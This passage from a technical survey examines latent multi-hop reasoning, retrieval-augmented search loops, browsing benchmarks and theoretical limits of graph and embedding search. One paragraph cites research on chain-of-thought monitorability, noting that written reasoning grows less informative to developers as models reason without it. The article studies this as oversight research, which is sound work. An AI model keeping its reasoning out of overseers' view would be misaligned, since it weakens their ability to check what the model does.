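Models did better at adding several separately recalled numbers than at following a chain with the same number of facts. Depth can also explain this, since a network can look up all the numbers in the same layers and then only has to add them. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with such sums, and proposed a test that involved adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

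Meaningless extra text helped too. When the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Such filler gives the network more positions at which to attempt lookups in parallel, but in an ordinary transformer it can't lengthen the chain of lookups, because each layer at each position reads only from the layers below it. Repeating the question had a similar effect.

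Later models go further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new questions for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, and told them to answer without reasoning. The service reported no reasoning on any run. In one group of questions, the model starts from a city, identifies the inventor who gave the city's airport its name, counts the letters in the surname and names the element with that atomic number. Each row of the table adds one step before the city:

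| Starting point | Astra, % correct | Sol, % correct | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube given as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, so the fall from 62% to 20% reflects a limit on combining facts rather than a missing fact. In the longer questions, a model could find Belgrade without working out which of the four capitals on the Danube is farthest downstream, because Belgrade is the only one whose airport is named after an inventor. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops and Sol's at two to three.

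A broader test gave similar results. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, assembled 37 benchmarks for models that answer without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Astra's gains were especially clear on tasks that need sequential steps, including chains of lookups.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Astra is a looped transformer, meaning text passes through some of its layers more than once. Subramani suspects that this matters a great deal, because a fact the network retrieves late can go back through layers that store other facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues' result with shared weights also supports this explanation. According to Subramani, OpenAI credits the model's greater general ability, not its looping.

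An OpenAI study from November 2026 partly supports both explanations. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also help. They studied this because developers check what models are doing partly by reading their written reasoning, which becomes less informative as models need it less.

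Allen-Zhu's near-guessing scores are compatible with Astra's four or five hops. Allen-Zhu's models were small and had seen one trillion word pieces, and only the largest transformers had begun to beat chance. He expects larger models to do better, with three-hop questions requiring still larger runs. Greenblatt's models improved in that order. Unlike Allen-Zhu's base models, commercial models have also had later training, including long practice on reasoning tasks.

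Whether the facts come from memory or the prompt does not explain the difference. Greenblatt also put lookup tables for every hop into the prompt, so the model had nothing to recall. Claude Opus 4.5 then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. That task needs only exact matching of names and numbers, but so does the birth-year test.

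The two studies conflict on what a developer can learn from perplexity. Allen-Zhu's linear models with 8 billion weights all had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the plain transformer of that size, yet they were worse at finding a stated fact amid 500 tokens of other text. Perplexity may therefore track latent reasoning as a developer scales up one design but mislead when used to compare different designs.

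### Written steps also help with single facts

Besides helping models combine facts, written steps help them recall single ones, as the first section described. Gekhman and colleagues asked models the same questions up to 100 times, with and without reasoning, and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers was right. That chance was higher with reasoning at every k, and in some cases nearly twice as high. With reasoning, the models could therefore recall facts that they almost never produced directly, even over many attempts. In one of the two question sets, reasoning did not clearly help more on complex questions than on simple ones, though there were too few complex questions to rule out a difference.

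When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong king. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then deleted the statement that revealed the answer from its reasoning, put the remaining facts in the prompt and switched reasoning off. The model still answered correctly. In effect, it had retrieved from its own weights the passages that a RAG system would have fetched from an external store.

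The passages a model writes for itself can be false. When every fact in the model's reasoning was correct, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time on one set of questions and 71.1% on the other. When at least one fact was wrong, it was right 26.4% and 32.2% of the time. Harder questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of the difference, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared answers to the same question.

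Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 25.9% to 80.9% on competition mathematics. The gain in recall was smaller, but 15 points is a large gain for questions that need no derivation. They then trained the model further by rewarding correct trivia answers, which raised its TriviaQA score to 70.0% but its score on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, only from 25.5% to 27.6%. On many of the questions it newly got right, the model reached the answer earlier in its text instead of reasoning more deeply.

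Most tasks draw on both recall and inference, so *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) places benchmarks on a continuum according to how much a model has to transform the information it recalls.

Better recall can raise multi-hop scores. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the Wikipedia articles behind HotpotQA, then had them write out the relevant articles from memory before answering each question. Because the models write the facts down, this is not latent reasoning in the sense used here, despite the title. When each training sequence contained two or four articles instead of one, the accuracy of a Llama model with three billion weights rose from 56.7% to 68.6%. The model also chose the right articles more often, and the share of those articles that it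 reproduced with wrong content fell from 31.2% to 18.3%.

Some of that gain may come from how Prato and colleagues grouped the articles. They packed together articles that the benchmark lists for the same question, which could give a model information about which articles belong together that ordinary training text lacks.

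## Alternating reasoning with search

A single search can use only the wording of the question. If the system searches again after the model has worked out part of the answer, the second query can include that part. The model writes a sub-question, a program searches the store, and the model uses the results to write the next query, until it has enough information to answer.

### The loop on the *Jaws* question

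In the small store from the section on retrieving passages once, a search for the whole question ranked the passage about Spielberg's birthplace joint last of five. A loop splits the question in two. The table shows how many important words each passage shares with each query:

| Passage | "Who was the director of *Jaws*?" | "Where was Steven Spielberg born?" |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Benchley, who wrote the novel *Jaws*, was born in New York City. | 1 | 1 |
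| Steven Spielberg was the director of *Jaws*. | 2 | 2 |
| The director Sidney Lumet was born in Philadelphia. | 1 | 1 |
| Steven Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. | 0 | 3 |
| The crew filmed *Jaws* on Martha's Vineyard. | 1 | 0 |

Each search now ranks the right passage first, so the reader needs only one passage per search. The second query would also work in a large store, because thousands of passages mention a birthplace but few mention Spielberg's.

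The two searches only look up facts, so the model still has to make inferences before, between and after them. It has to see that it needs the director first, replace "the director of *Jaws*" with "Steven Spielberg" after reading the first passage, and recognise that Cincinnati answers the original question. Each step is easier than getting from *Jaws* to Cincinnati at once, but a mistake in one carries into later steps. If the model mistakes Benchley for the director, the second search correctly returns New York City as his birthplace, and nothing in that passage reveals the error.

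### Prompting a model to search

Press and colleagues proposed the prompting method Self-Ask in 2022, in the study that introduced the compositionality gap. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it and repeats this until it can answer the original question. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Self-Ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three multi-hop benchmarks.

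Khot, Sabharwal and two colleagues, who had earlier built MuSiQue, developed IRCoT, which searches after every sentence of a chain of thought. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) illustrates the need for this with a question about the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The Wikipedia article on the ride does not name the country. The model first has to work out that the manufacturer is Mack Rides, then search for that company to find the country.

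IRCoT first searches with the whole question as the query. The model writes one sentence of reasoning from the paragraphs found so far, and the program uses that sentence as the next query. The loop ends when the model writes "answer is" or after eight steps. A reader then answers the question from the collected paragraphs, which are capped at 15.

Khot and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search, using GPT-3 and 500 questions from each benchmark. Recall is the share of needed paragraphs that the system found. The figures are gains in points:

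| Benchmark | Gain in recall | Gain in answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 7.1 |

The model also made fewer factual errors. In a check of 40 questions per benchmark, the number of chains with at least one error was 50% lower on HotpotQA and 40% lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than with a single search. Flan-T5 with three billion weights, using IRCoT, even beat a GPT-3 model 58 times its size that used a single search. However, the stores for 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue were small, as they contained only the paragraphs that come with the benchmarks' questions.

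### Training a model to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to alternate reasoning with search, rather than only showing it how in a prompt. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The model reasons in writing and puts a query between two markers when it needs a fact. A program then pauses the model, adds the three best-matching Wikipedia passages to the text and lets it continue. An attempt ends when the model marks its answer or reaches the limit on steps.

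The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no direct reward for a good query or a sound reasoning step. With this reward, Jin and colleagues could train the model without examples of good searches, which they did not have. *ReSearch* (2025), released the same month, also trains the loop without examples of reasoning steps.

The text of an attempt mixes words that the model wrote with passages that the search engine returned. Ordinary reinforcement learning would adjust the probability of all of them. A right answer would then also train the model to reproduce the Wikipedia passages, and a wrong one would train it to avoid them, although it chose neither. Jin and colleagues therefore exclude retrieved text from the quantity that training maximises:

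objective = Σ I(t) × g(t) / Σ I(t)

Here g(t) is the contribution of token t, and I(t) is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if the search engine returned it. The model still reads the retrieved passages, and they affect what it writes next, but training changes only how it reasons, searches and answers.

The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Natural Questions mostly needs one fact, and the other three sets are multi-hop:

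| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 13.4 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 |
| One search (RAG) | 34.9 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 |
| IRCoT | 22.4 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 |
| Search-R1, retrieved text in the objective | 38.8 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 10.8 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 |

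Excluding retrieved text added between 6 and 11 points on each of these sets. IRCoT, which had helped much older models, did worse than a single search on three of the four. Prompting may be an unreliable way to get a small model to search, although exact-match scoring also penalizes correct answers surrounded by extra words.

Only part of Search-R1's lead over RAG comes from searching repeatedly. The RAG model had no reinforcement learning, which raises scores even without search, as the fourth row shows, perhaps partly because the model learns to give answers in the expected form. Jin and colleagues did not train a model limited to one search, which would have isolated the value of later searches.

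Search-R1 was trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on five other datasets. It beat RAG by 5 and 7 points on the two that mostly need one fact, and by 14, 15 and 22 points on the three multi-hop ones. This is some evidence that the benefit isn't only a better answer format, which should not depend so much on the number of hops. A version with three billion parameters gained much less, and on MuSiQue one of its two variants barely improved on RAG (4.9% against 4.7%).

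### Deciding when to search

IRCoT searches after every sentence, even when the sentence states something the model knows well. That is wasteful for a reasoning model, which may write more than 10,000 tokens per question. In *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a separate program decides at the end of each reasoning step whether the model needs a search. It calculates an uncertainty score from three signals:

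- The model rates its confidence in its current conclusion from 0 to 100 (weight 0.40).
- The program searches for each name in the step and measures how evenly the matches spread over different documents (weight 0.35).
- At important steps, the model writes three alternative continuations, and the program checks whether they agree (weight 0.25).

A small network then decides whether to search, using the score, the reasoning so far and the record of earlier searches. Guo and colleagues trained it to maximise the F1 of the final answer minus penalties for the number of searches and the delay they cause. These are the results on MuSiQue with a 32-billion-weight version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

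| Method | Searches per question | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 48.7 |
| One search | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| Random timing | 1.8 | 62.7 |
| IRCoT | 3.4 | 65.4 |
| Search-R1 | 2.4 | 66.8 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 1.8 | 71.2 |

The comparison with random timing is the most informative because the number of searches is the same, yet the scores differ by 8.5 points. Knowing that a fact is missing therefore matters in its own right. The advantage over IRCoT also grew with the number of hops, from 3.2 points on two-hop questions to 8.4 on four-hop ones.

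One example asks for the director of the Best Picture winner from the year when the Berlin Wall came down. The model recalled 1989 without a search, searched to check its recollection that *Driving Miss Daisy* won, and then searched for the director. IRCoT made four searches, some of them for well-known facts. The question has two defensible answers because the ceremony held in 1989 gave the award to *Rain Man*, and a search on the film or its director would not show which answer the question's writer meant.

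The differences between rows are more reliable than the scores. A closed-book F1 of 48.7 is surprisingly high for this model, well above GPT-5's closed-book score on the MuSiQue sample in *Hi-Q*. Guo and colleagues also trained the small network on MuSiQue, though when they trained it on HotpotQA instead, the score on MuSiQue was still 68.9, about two points ahead of Search-R1.

### Separating searching from reasoning

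A system's overall score does not show whether its errors came from failed searches or failed inference. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require between two and 15 Wikipedia articles. One question asks who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won his for best actor. The tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, under several conditions:

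| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No search | 40.8 |
| One search, four articles | 47.4 |
| Repeated search | 66 |
| All needed articles supplied | 72.9 |

A single search with four results found only 15% of the needed articles, which explains why it helped so little. Repeated search closed more than three quarters of the performance gap between no search and having every needed article, but it required much more retrieval. The model ran five rounds of five queries, and each query could return ten articles.

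The model also needed planning instructions to search well. Without them, it tended to repeat similar queries and keep searching in the wrong direction, and five rounds raised its accuracy only from about 45% to 52%. Krishna and colleagues then showed it examples of good query sequences and told it not to repeat itself. This version achieved the 66%, but it also retrieved ten articles per query instead of two, so better planning accounts for only part of the improvement.

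Even when given all the articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on 27% of questions. About 80% of those errors were on questions involving arithmetic, tables or a final operation such as converting a year into Roman numerals. Searching for more facts would not directly fix such errors. Yet on questions with arithmetic, repeated search did better than supplying the articles. Stepwise search had the same advantage in the chemistry tests of Astaraki and colleagues.

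BrowseComp, released by OpenAI in 2025, is a harder test. Its 1,266 questions ask for obscure facts that take long searches to find, but the answers are short and easy to check. Models usually search the live web to answer them, so two scores may differ because one laboratory had a better search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removed this problem by replacing the live web with a fixed set of documents.

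They gave OpenAI's model o3 the questions with their answers and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, and 830 questions survived. The store contains those pages and many misleading ones, 100,195 documents in all. A question needs about six of them on average. Chen and colleagues then combined each model with two retrievers, a word-matching search called BM25 and a much better embedding model. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column is for the embedding model:

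| Model | Word matching | Embedding model | Gain | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | +6.9 | 0.9 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion weights | 3.9 | 10.4 | +6.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | +20.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | +20.6 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | +14.2 | 18.4 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | +14.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | +14.2 | 21.7 |

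Every model gained from the better retriever, and the mid-level ones gained the most. The two weakest rarely searched, so they had few results to improve. The strongest could partly make up for a poor retriever by searching again with other words. A better model helped more than a better retriever. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points when the retriever used word matching and 35 when it used the embedding model.

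When Chen and colleagues also gave models all the needed documents, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. Six points of Qwen's shortfall came from documents that exceeded its input limit. The gap between the two models was 10 points, compared with 25 when they had to search with the embedding model. Most of the 25-point gap therefore comes from how they search.

Alternating reasoning with search improved recall in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. When they used the whole question as a single query, the 100 best word matches contained 4.7% of the needed documents. GPT-5, using the same word matching, found 61.7% of them in about 23 searches that returned five documents each. Those searches returned at most about 116 documents in total, so the improvement came almost entirely from better queries. Some of the queries may have drawn on memory, as GPT-5's queries did in *Hi-Q*,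 because a model that recalls a likely answer can search for it by name.

Scores also depend on how much a model reasons and searches. With the embedding model, gpt-oss-120B scored 24.9% on its low reasoning setting and 42.9% on its high one, and its searches rose from about two to 18 per question. The weights were the same, so the gain may come from more searching, longer reasoning or both. The Search-R1 model, which was trained on questions that need few searches, made fewer than two per question here and did no better than Qwen3-32B.

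Because o3 found most of the supporting pages, the store may suit models that search the way o3 does. The store is also small. When Chen and colleagues added almost ten million other documents, nearly a hundred times the original number, accuracy with the embedding model fell from 10.4% to 7.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 10.4% to 8.3% for Search-R1. They did not report this test for any strong model. *CORE* (2026) describes a newer version of the benchmark that uses an independently built collection of 400 billion tokens of web text. The new version keeps a question only if a program, a separate AI agent and human reviewers confirm that the collection supports every hop.

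### What frontier scores show

On the original BrowseComp, the best models now answer about nine questions in ten. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for that model, gives these scores:

| Model | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 |

R&D World (2026) reproduces search-test results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies a model's release. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working alone and 93.3% when several agents worked together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it scored 94.2% on DeepSearchQA, a similar test.

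These scores show that current models can sustain long searches in which many steps depend on earlier ones, but not how much inference a model did in each step. OpenAI's table gives a single BrowseComp score per model, with no closed-book run and no run with the evidence supplied. The web also changes, and the questions date from 2025, so a model might find pages that discuss them. The five extra points from using several agents came without any change to the model's weights.

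In Subramani's tests, Astra could combine about twice as many facts as Sol without written steps. But their BrowseComp scores differ by 1.1 points, or 14 questions if OpenAI ran the full set, and chance could explain that gap. Latent reasoning may matter little when a model can write down each result and search again. Both models may also be near the benchmark's ceiling, since some of the questions may be faulty. Chen and colleagues' annotators rejected 175 of the 1,005 questions they checked, mostly because they could not find sufficient evidence.

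### Whether the loop supports the strong claim

When a model alternates reasoning with search, it writes every query and the store only responds. This appears to prove the strong claim that the store supplies facts and the model does all the combining. BrowseComp-Plus supports this reading, since accuracy ranged from 10% to 70% depending on the model, with the same documents and retriever.

One reply is that alternating reasoning with search makes the inference much smaller, because it turns a multi-hop question into several lookups and the model only has to carry one result forward at a time. *Optimizing Question Semantic Space for Dynamic Retrieval-Augmented Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carries the result forward in a separate step. The system first splits a question into parts. The second part might be "Who is the child of the director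 from #1#?", where #1# stands for the answer to the first part. After the first search finds a passage naming the director, a model rewrites the second part as "Who is the child of Anjan Choudhury?" and searches again.

A seven-billion-parameter model, trained on about 13,000 examples, does the rewriting. With GPT-3.5 writing the final answers, the system scored an F1 of 62.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, against 55.2 for IRCoT. On HotpotQA, which it had not trained on, it scored 60.9 against IRCoT's 38.1. The system also uses a specially trained retriever, so the scores do not measure the rewriting alone. They still suggest that a small model can handle the inference between two lookups when the question's wording already sets out their order.

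The reply is right that each step is small, but a model with all the facts in its prompt can also take small steps by writing down one result at a time. Gu and colleagues found that a chain of thought helped models that had no search. Search adds the missing facts, as the strong claim predicts. The loop is therefore consistent with the narrow version of the claim, that a store does not improve a model's ability to combine facts. But Search-R1 improved most on the multi-hop datasets it had not trained on, which refutes the broader version, that retrieval helps only with single-fact questions.

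The reply also works less well for questions that don't make their steps clear. The *Jaws* question has an obvious order, but a BrowseComp question may list five characteristics of an unnamed person, each of which fits thousands of people. The model has to decide which clue narrows the search most, propose candidates, check them against the other clues and abandon searches that lead nowhere. Splitting such a question into lookups takes more inference than answering any one of the lookups.

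Giving a weaker model the queries that a stronger model wrote, along with their results, could measure how much of the performance difference between them comes from choosing queries. If the weaker model then matched the stronger one, query choice would account for the difference. Supplying all the needed documents is a cruder test because it also removes the misleading passages that any real search returns.

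## How much a model must already know for search to be short

Searching in a loop is practical only if it takes few searches. Two were enough for the *Jaws* question because its wording gave the lookups in order. Other questions leave a model with many possible searches and little basis for choosing between them. *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible* (Blum, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many searches a model needs for such questions, depending on what it already knows.

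### Answering as finding a path

In this analysis, every entity is a point and every fact is a link between two points. The store contains all the true links, and the model knows some of them from its weights. A question names two points, and the model has to find a chain of true links between them. For example, "Alice likes pizza" and "pizza is an Italian food" connect Alice with Italian food. The model can use the links it knows without searching. To learn another one, it names an entity, and the search returns one of that entity's true neighbours, picked at random. The random choice represents the unreliability of real search engines.

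Suppose there are n entities, every pair is linked, and the model knows none of the links. The two entities in the question are neighbours, but a search on one returns the other only about once in n attempts. It is faster to collect neighbours of both entities until the same neighbour appears on both lists.

The birthday problem explains how long this takes. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over half, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Likewise, 500 neighbours on each list form 250,000 pairs. With a million entities, each pair has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the chance of at least one match is about 22%. An even chance takes about 830 searches from each end, or 1,700 in total. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of searches, so the number of searches needed for n entities grows with √n, which is 1,000 here. Blum and colleagues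 prove that no method restricted to links it has seen can beat √n by more than a constant factor. Looking for longer chains doesn't help, because any chain requires some search to return an entity the model has already seen.

### From islands to one connected mass

Real facts are sparser than this, so Blum and colleagues also study networks in which only some pairs of entities are linked, at random, and the model knows a random share of those links. The number of searches depends on c, the average number of known links per entity. If c is below 1, the known links form small, separate groups, the largest with on the order of log n entities. The number of searches then still grows roughly with √n.

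If c is above 1, a single connected mass appears that contains a fixed share γ of all entities. An entity is outside the mass only if none of its known links lead into it, which gives the equation γ = 1 − exp(−cγ). To answer a question, the model searches from each of the two entities until it gets a neighbour inside the mass, and then follows links it already knows. About a share γ of each entity's neighbours lie in the mass, so this takes about 1/γ searches from each end:

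| Known links per entity (c) | Share of entities in the mass (γ) | Expected searches (2/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 11.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 2.1 |

These numbers are the same for a thousand entities as for a billion. They are also on the high side, because a question needs no search when both of its entities are already in the mass. The formal proof is more conservative than the table. It assumes many more known links per entity and guarantees only that at least a fraction γ/3 of each entity's neighbours are in the mass, which allows up to 6/γ searches.

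Storing more facts does not always shorten the search. In another example, the entities form two halves, each with a hub linked to everything else in its half. The model has stored all these links, but not the one link that joins a random non-hub entity in one half to a random non-hub entity in the other. With a million entities, it has stored 999,998 of the 999,999 links. But when a question names one entity from each half, the model has to find the missing link, and the stored links don't narrow down the 499,999 candidates on either side.

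Trying the entities one by one takes about 750,000 searches on average, because half of the searches on the right entity return its hub instead. A search tool that never returned a link the model already knew would cut this to about 250,000, but the number would still grow in proportion to n. A model that knew only two of every entity's 40 links, chosen at random, would need two or three searches.

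### What the store cannot supply

The store contains every fact in all of these cases, yet the number of searches ranges from two to hundreds of thousands. An external store therefore cannot fully replace internal knowledge in this model, because the language model uses internal knowledge to decide where to look, as GPT-5 did for its search queries in *Hi-Q*.

The knowledge doesn't have to be in the weights. The mathematics counts any link the model can use without searching, so a map of the main links in the prompt would work just as well. The results rule out only a model that has no overview and relies on a tool returning one random fact at a time. Blum and colleagues ran no experiments, but they suggest training models on text with different proportions of a specialist field, such as medicine, to see whether denser knowledge makes retrieval more efficient.

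Internal knowledge can also be wrong. Suppose the model proposes a chain of k links, each correct with probability r, and can check any link against the store. Finding a fully correct chain then takes on the order of k/r^k checks. For four links, that is about 6 checks at r = 0.9 and 64 at r = 0.5.

### With a better search tool

Real search engines match the meaning of a query, and facts have types, such as "director of" or "born in". Unlike Blum and colleagues' questions, which name two entities and no relation, the *Jaws* question names one entity and two relations. Two searches therefore answer it whether the store contains a thousand facts or a billion, and the model doesn't need to know anything about films.

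Search tools for networks of facts already use the types of links between entities. *CARA* (2026) describes a tool that lets a model restrict an entity's neighbours to certain types of link and then ranks the rest against a sub-question. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) also gives a model a network with typed entities and links. In the formal model of *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), looking up an entity returns its text and a short list of labelled links. With such a tool, a model following k named relations needs about k lookups, so the √n result does not apply.

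Blum and colleagues also consider a much stronger tool of their own. Given any entity, it returns every true link leading out of the island of known links that contains that entity. In a random network with barely enough links to stay connected, and with only small islands known, the number of searches still grows at least as fast as √n/(log n)³. Because of the divisor, the formula gives less than one search for a million entities and about 47 for a trillion. The bound therefore still grows with n, but it doesn't support the estimate of a thousand searches.

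The stronger tool removes the other two obstacles. It finds the missing link between the two halves in one search, because no other link leads out of either half. When every pair of entities is linked, one search from either entity returns the direct link between them.

A well-connected model still needs only a constant number of searches with any tool better than the random one, but real search engines aren't better in every respect. They usually return the same passages for the same query, so a model that gets no useful result has to think of a different query instead of repeating the search.

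The lower bounds matter most for questions that do not name the relations, such as how two people are connected, and for relations with thousands of possible values, as in many BrowseComp questions.

### Combinations that one vector cannot retrieve

Embedding search has a separate limit, which would apply even if the model knew exactly what to look for. Suppose each document is a point on a circle and a query returns the two nearest points. With four documents A, B, C and D in that order, a query can return any two neighbours but never A and C together, or B and D. Vectors with more numbers, meaning a higher dimension d, allow more combinations. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) calculate the dimension needed for every possible set of k documents out of n to be retrievable by some query.

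All vectors have length 1, and every wanted document must outscore every unwanted one by at least 2γ, where γ now stands for half the required gap. Two queries that want different sets must rank some pair of documents in opposite orders, each by at least 2γ, which forces the two query vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits the number of queries to (1 + 1/γ)^d. One query for each set then requires

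d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the embedding dimension d must be at least 12 for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096 dimensions, and those for web search usually have fewer than 1,000. The bound therefore doesn't rule out retrieval for questions that need two to four passages. A loop doesn't even need to retrieve those passages together, because each search needs to return only one of them.

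Weller and colleagues argue that real vectors need far more numbers than the minimum. When they adjusted document vectors directly, with no language involved, 45 numbers per vector were enough to retrieve every pair from up to 626 documents. From a curve fitted to these results, they estimated that 1,024 numbers would be enough for up to 4 million documents, which is far beyond the data.

They also built a test set called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a person likes, and each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing. The right answer is always two people, drawn from a pool of only 46 so that the questions cover nearly every possible pair. A smaller version contains just those 46 documents. The figures are the percentages of the right documents that each system found:

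| System | 46 documents, top 2 results | 50,000 documents, top 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embed | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 97.8 | 93.6 |

The first three systems use one vector per document, and GTE-ModernColBERT uses many. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents at once, answered every question correctly. BM25 did well because the questions repeat words from the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items with synonyms, BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, and most of the single-vector models scored higher.

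### Replies to the LIMIT result

Several groups replied that dimension cannot explain these failures. Weller and colleagues first published a weaker bound that required no gap between the scores. *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that without a gap, vectors of about 2k numbers are enough, however many documents there are. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that LIMIT therefore needs only five numbers per vector. Such short vectors can separate documents by differences too small for a computer to store, so Weller and colleagues' revised bound requires a gap.

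Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, found that even the widest possible gap needs a dimension proportional only to k log(n/k), which grows slowly with the number of documents, n. In the ICML version of their paper, Wang and colleagues put the widest gap at about 1/√k for large stores, so it shrinks as k grows and is about 0.03 for sets of 1,000. Weller and colleagues' figure of 3,296 assumes a gap of 0.2, which no number of dimensions can provide for every set of 1,000.

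On LIMIT, vectors of 12 numbers are enough for the 46 documents when Weller and colleagues adjust the vectors directly, yet models that use vectors of thousands of numbers fail. S and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusual documents, which are long lists of unrelated items. One vector has to represent all 48 things a person likes, so a single item has little influence on the score. Irrelevant documents can then outscore the right one by chance, and this happens more often as the store grows.

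S and colleagues also trained single-vector models on part of LIMIT, which raised the share of right documents found in the top ten results from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues reached only 2.8% by training on similar questions about other items. The difference may arise because a model trained on LIMIT itself can learn which 46 documents are ever right. Picking ten of those at random would find 22% of the right documents. The training also lowered scores on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, by more than 40%. Multi-vector models reached 98% on LIMIT and lost only about 1% on MS MARCO.

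Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, separated the two causes on 20 datasets. They kept each model's document vectors fixed and used the right answers to calculate the best possible vector for every question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The models' own question vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%. This shows that the document vectors are seldom the bottleneck on current benchmarks. It doesn't disprove Weller and colleagues' bound, since existing test sets cover only a tiny fraction of all possible combinations.

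The query vectors are the weak point, and training on examples did not fix them. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where the right documents often share few words with the question, a trained Qwen model retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task that a small network could do perfectly, but that no method relying only on averages over the training data could learn in a reasonable time. A method that looks at individual examples can solve it quickly.

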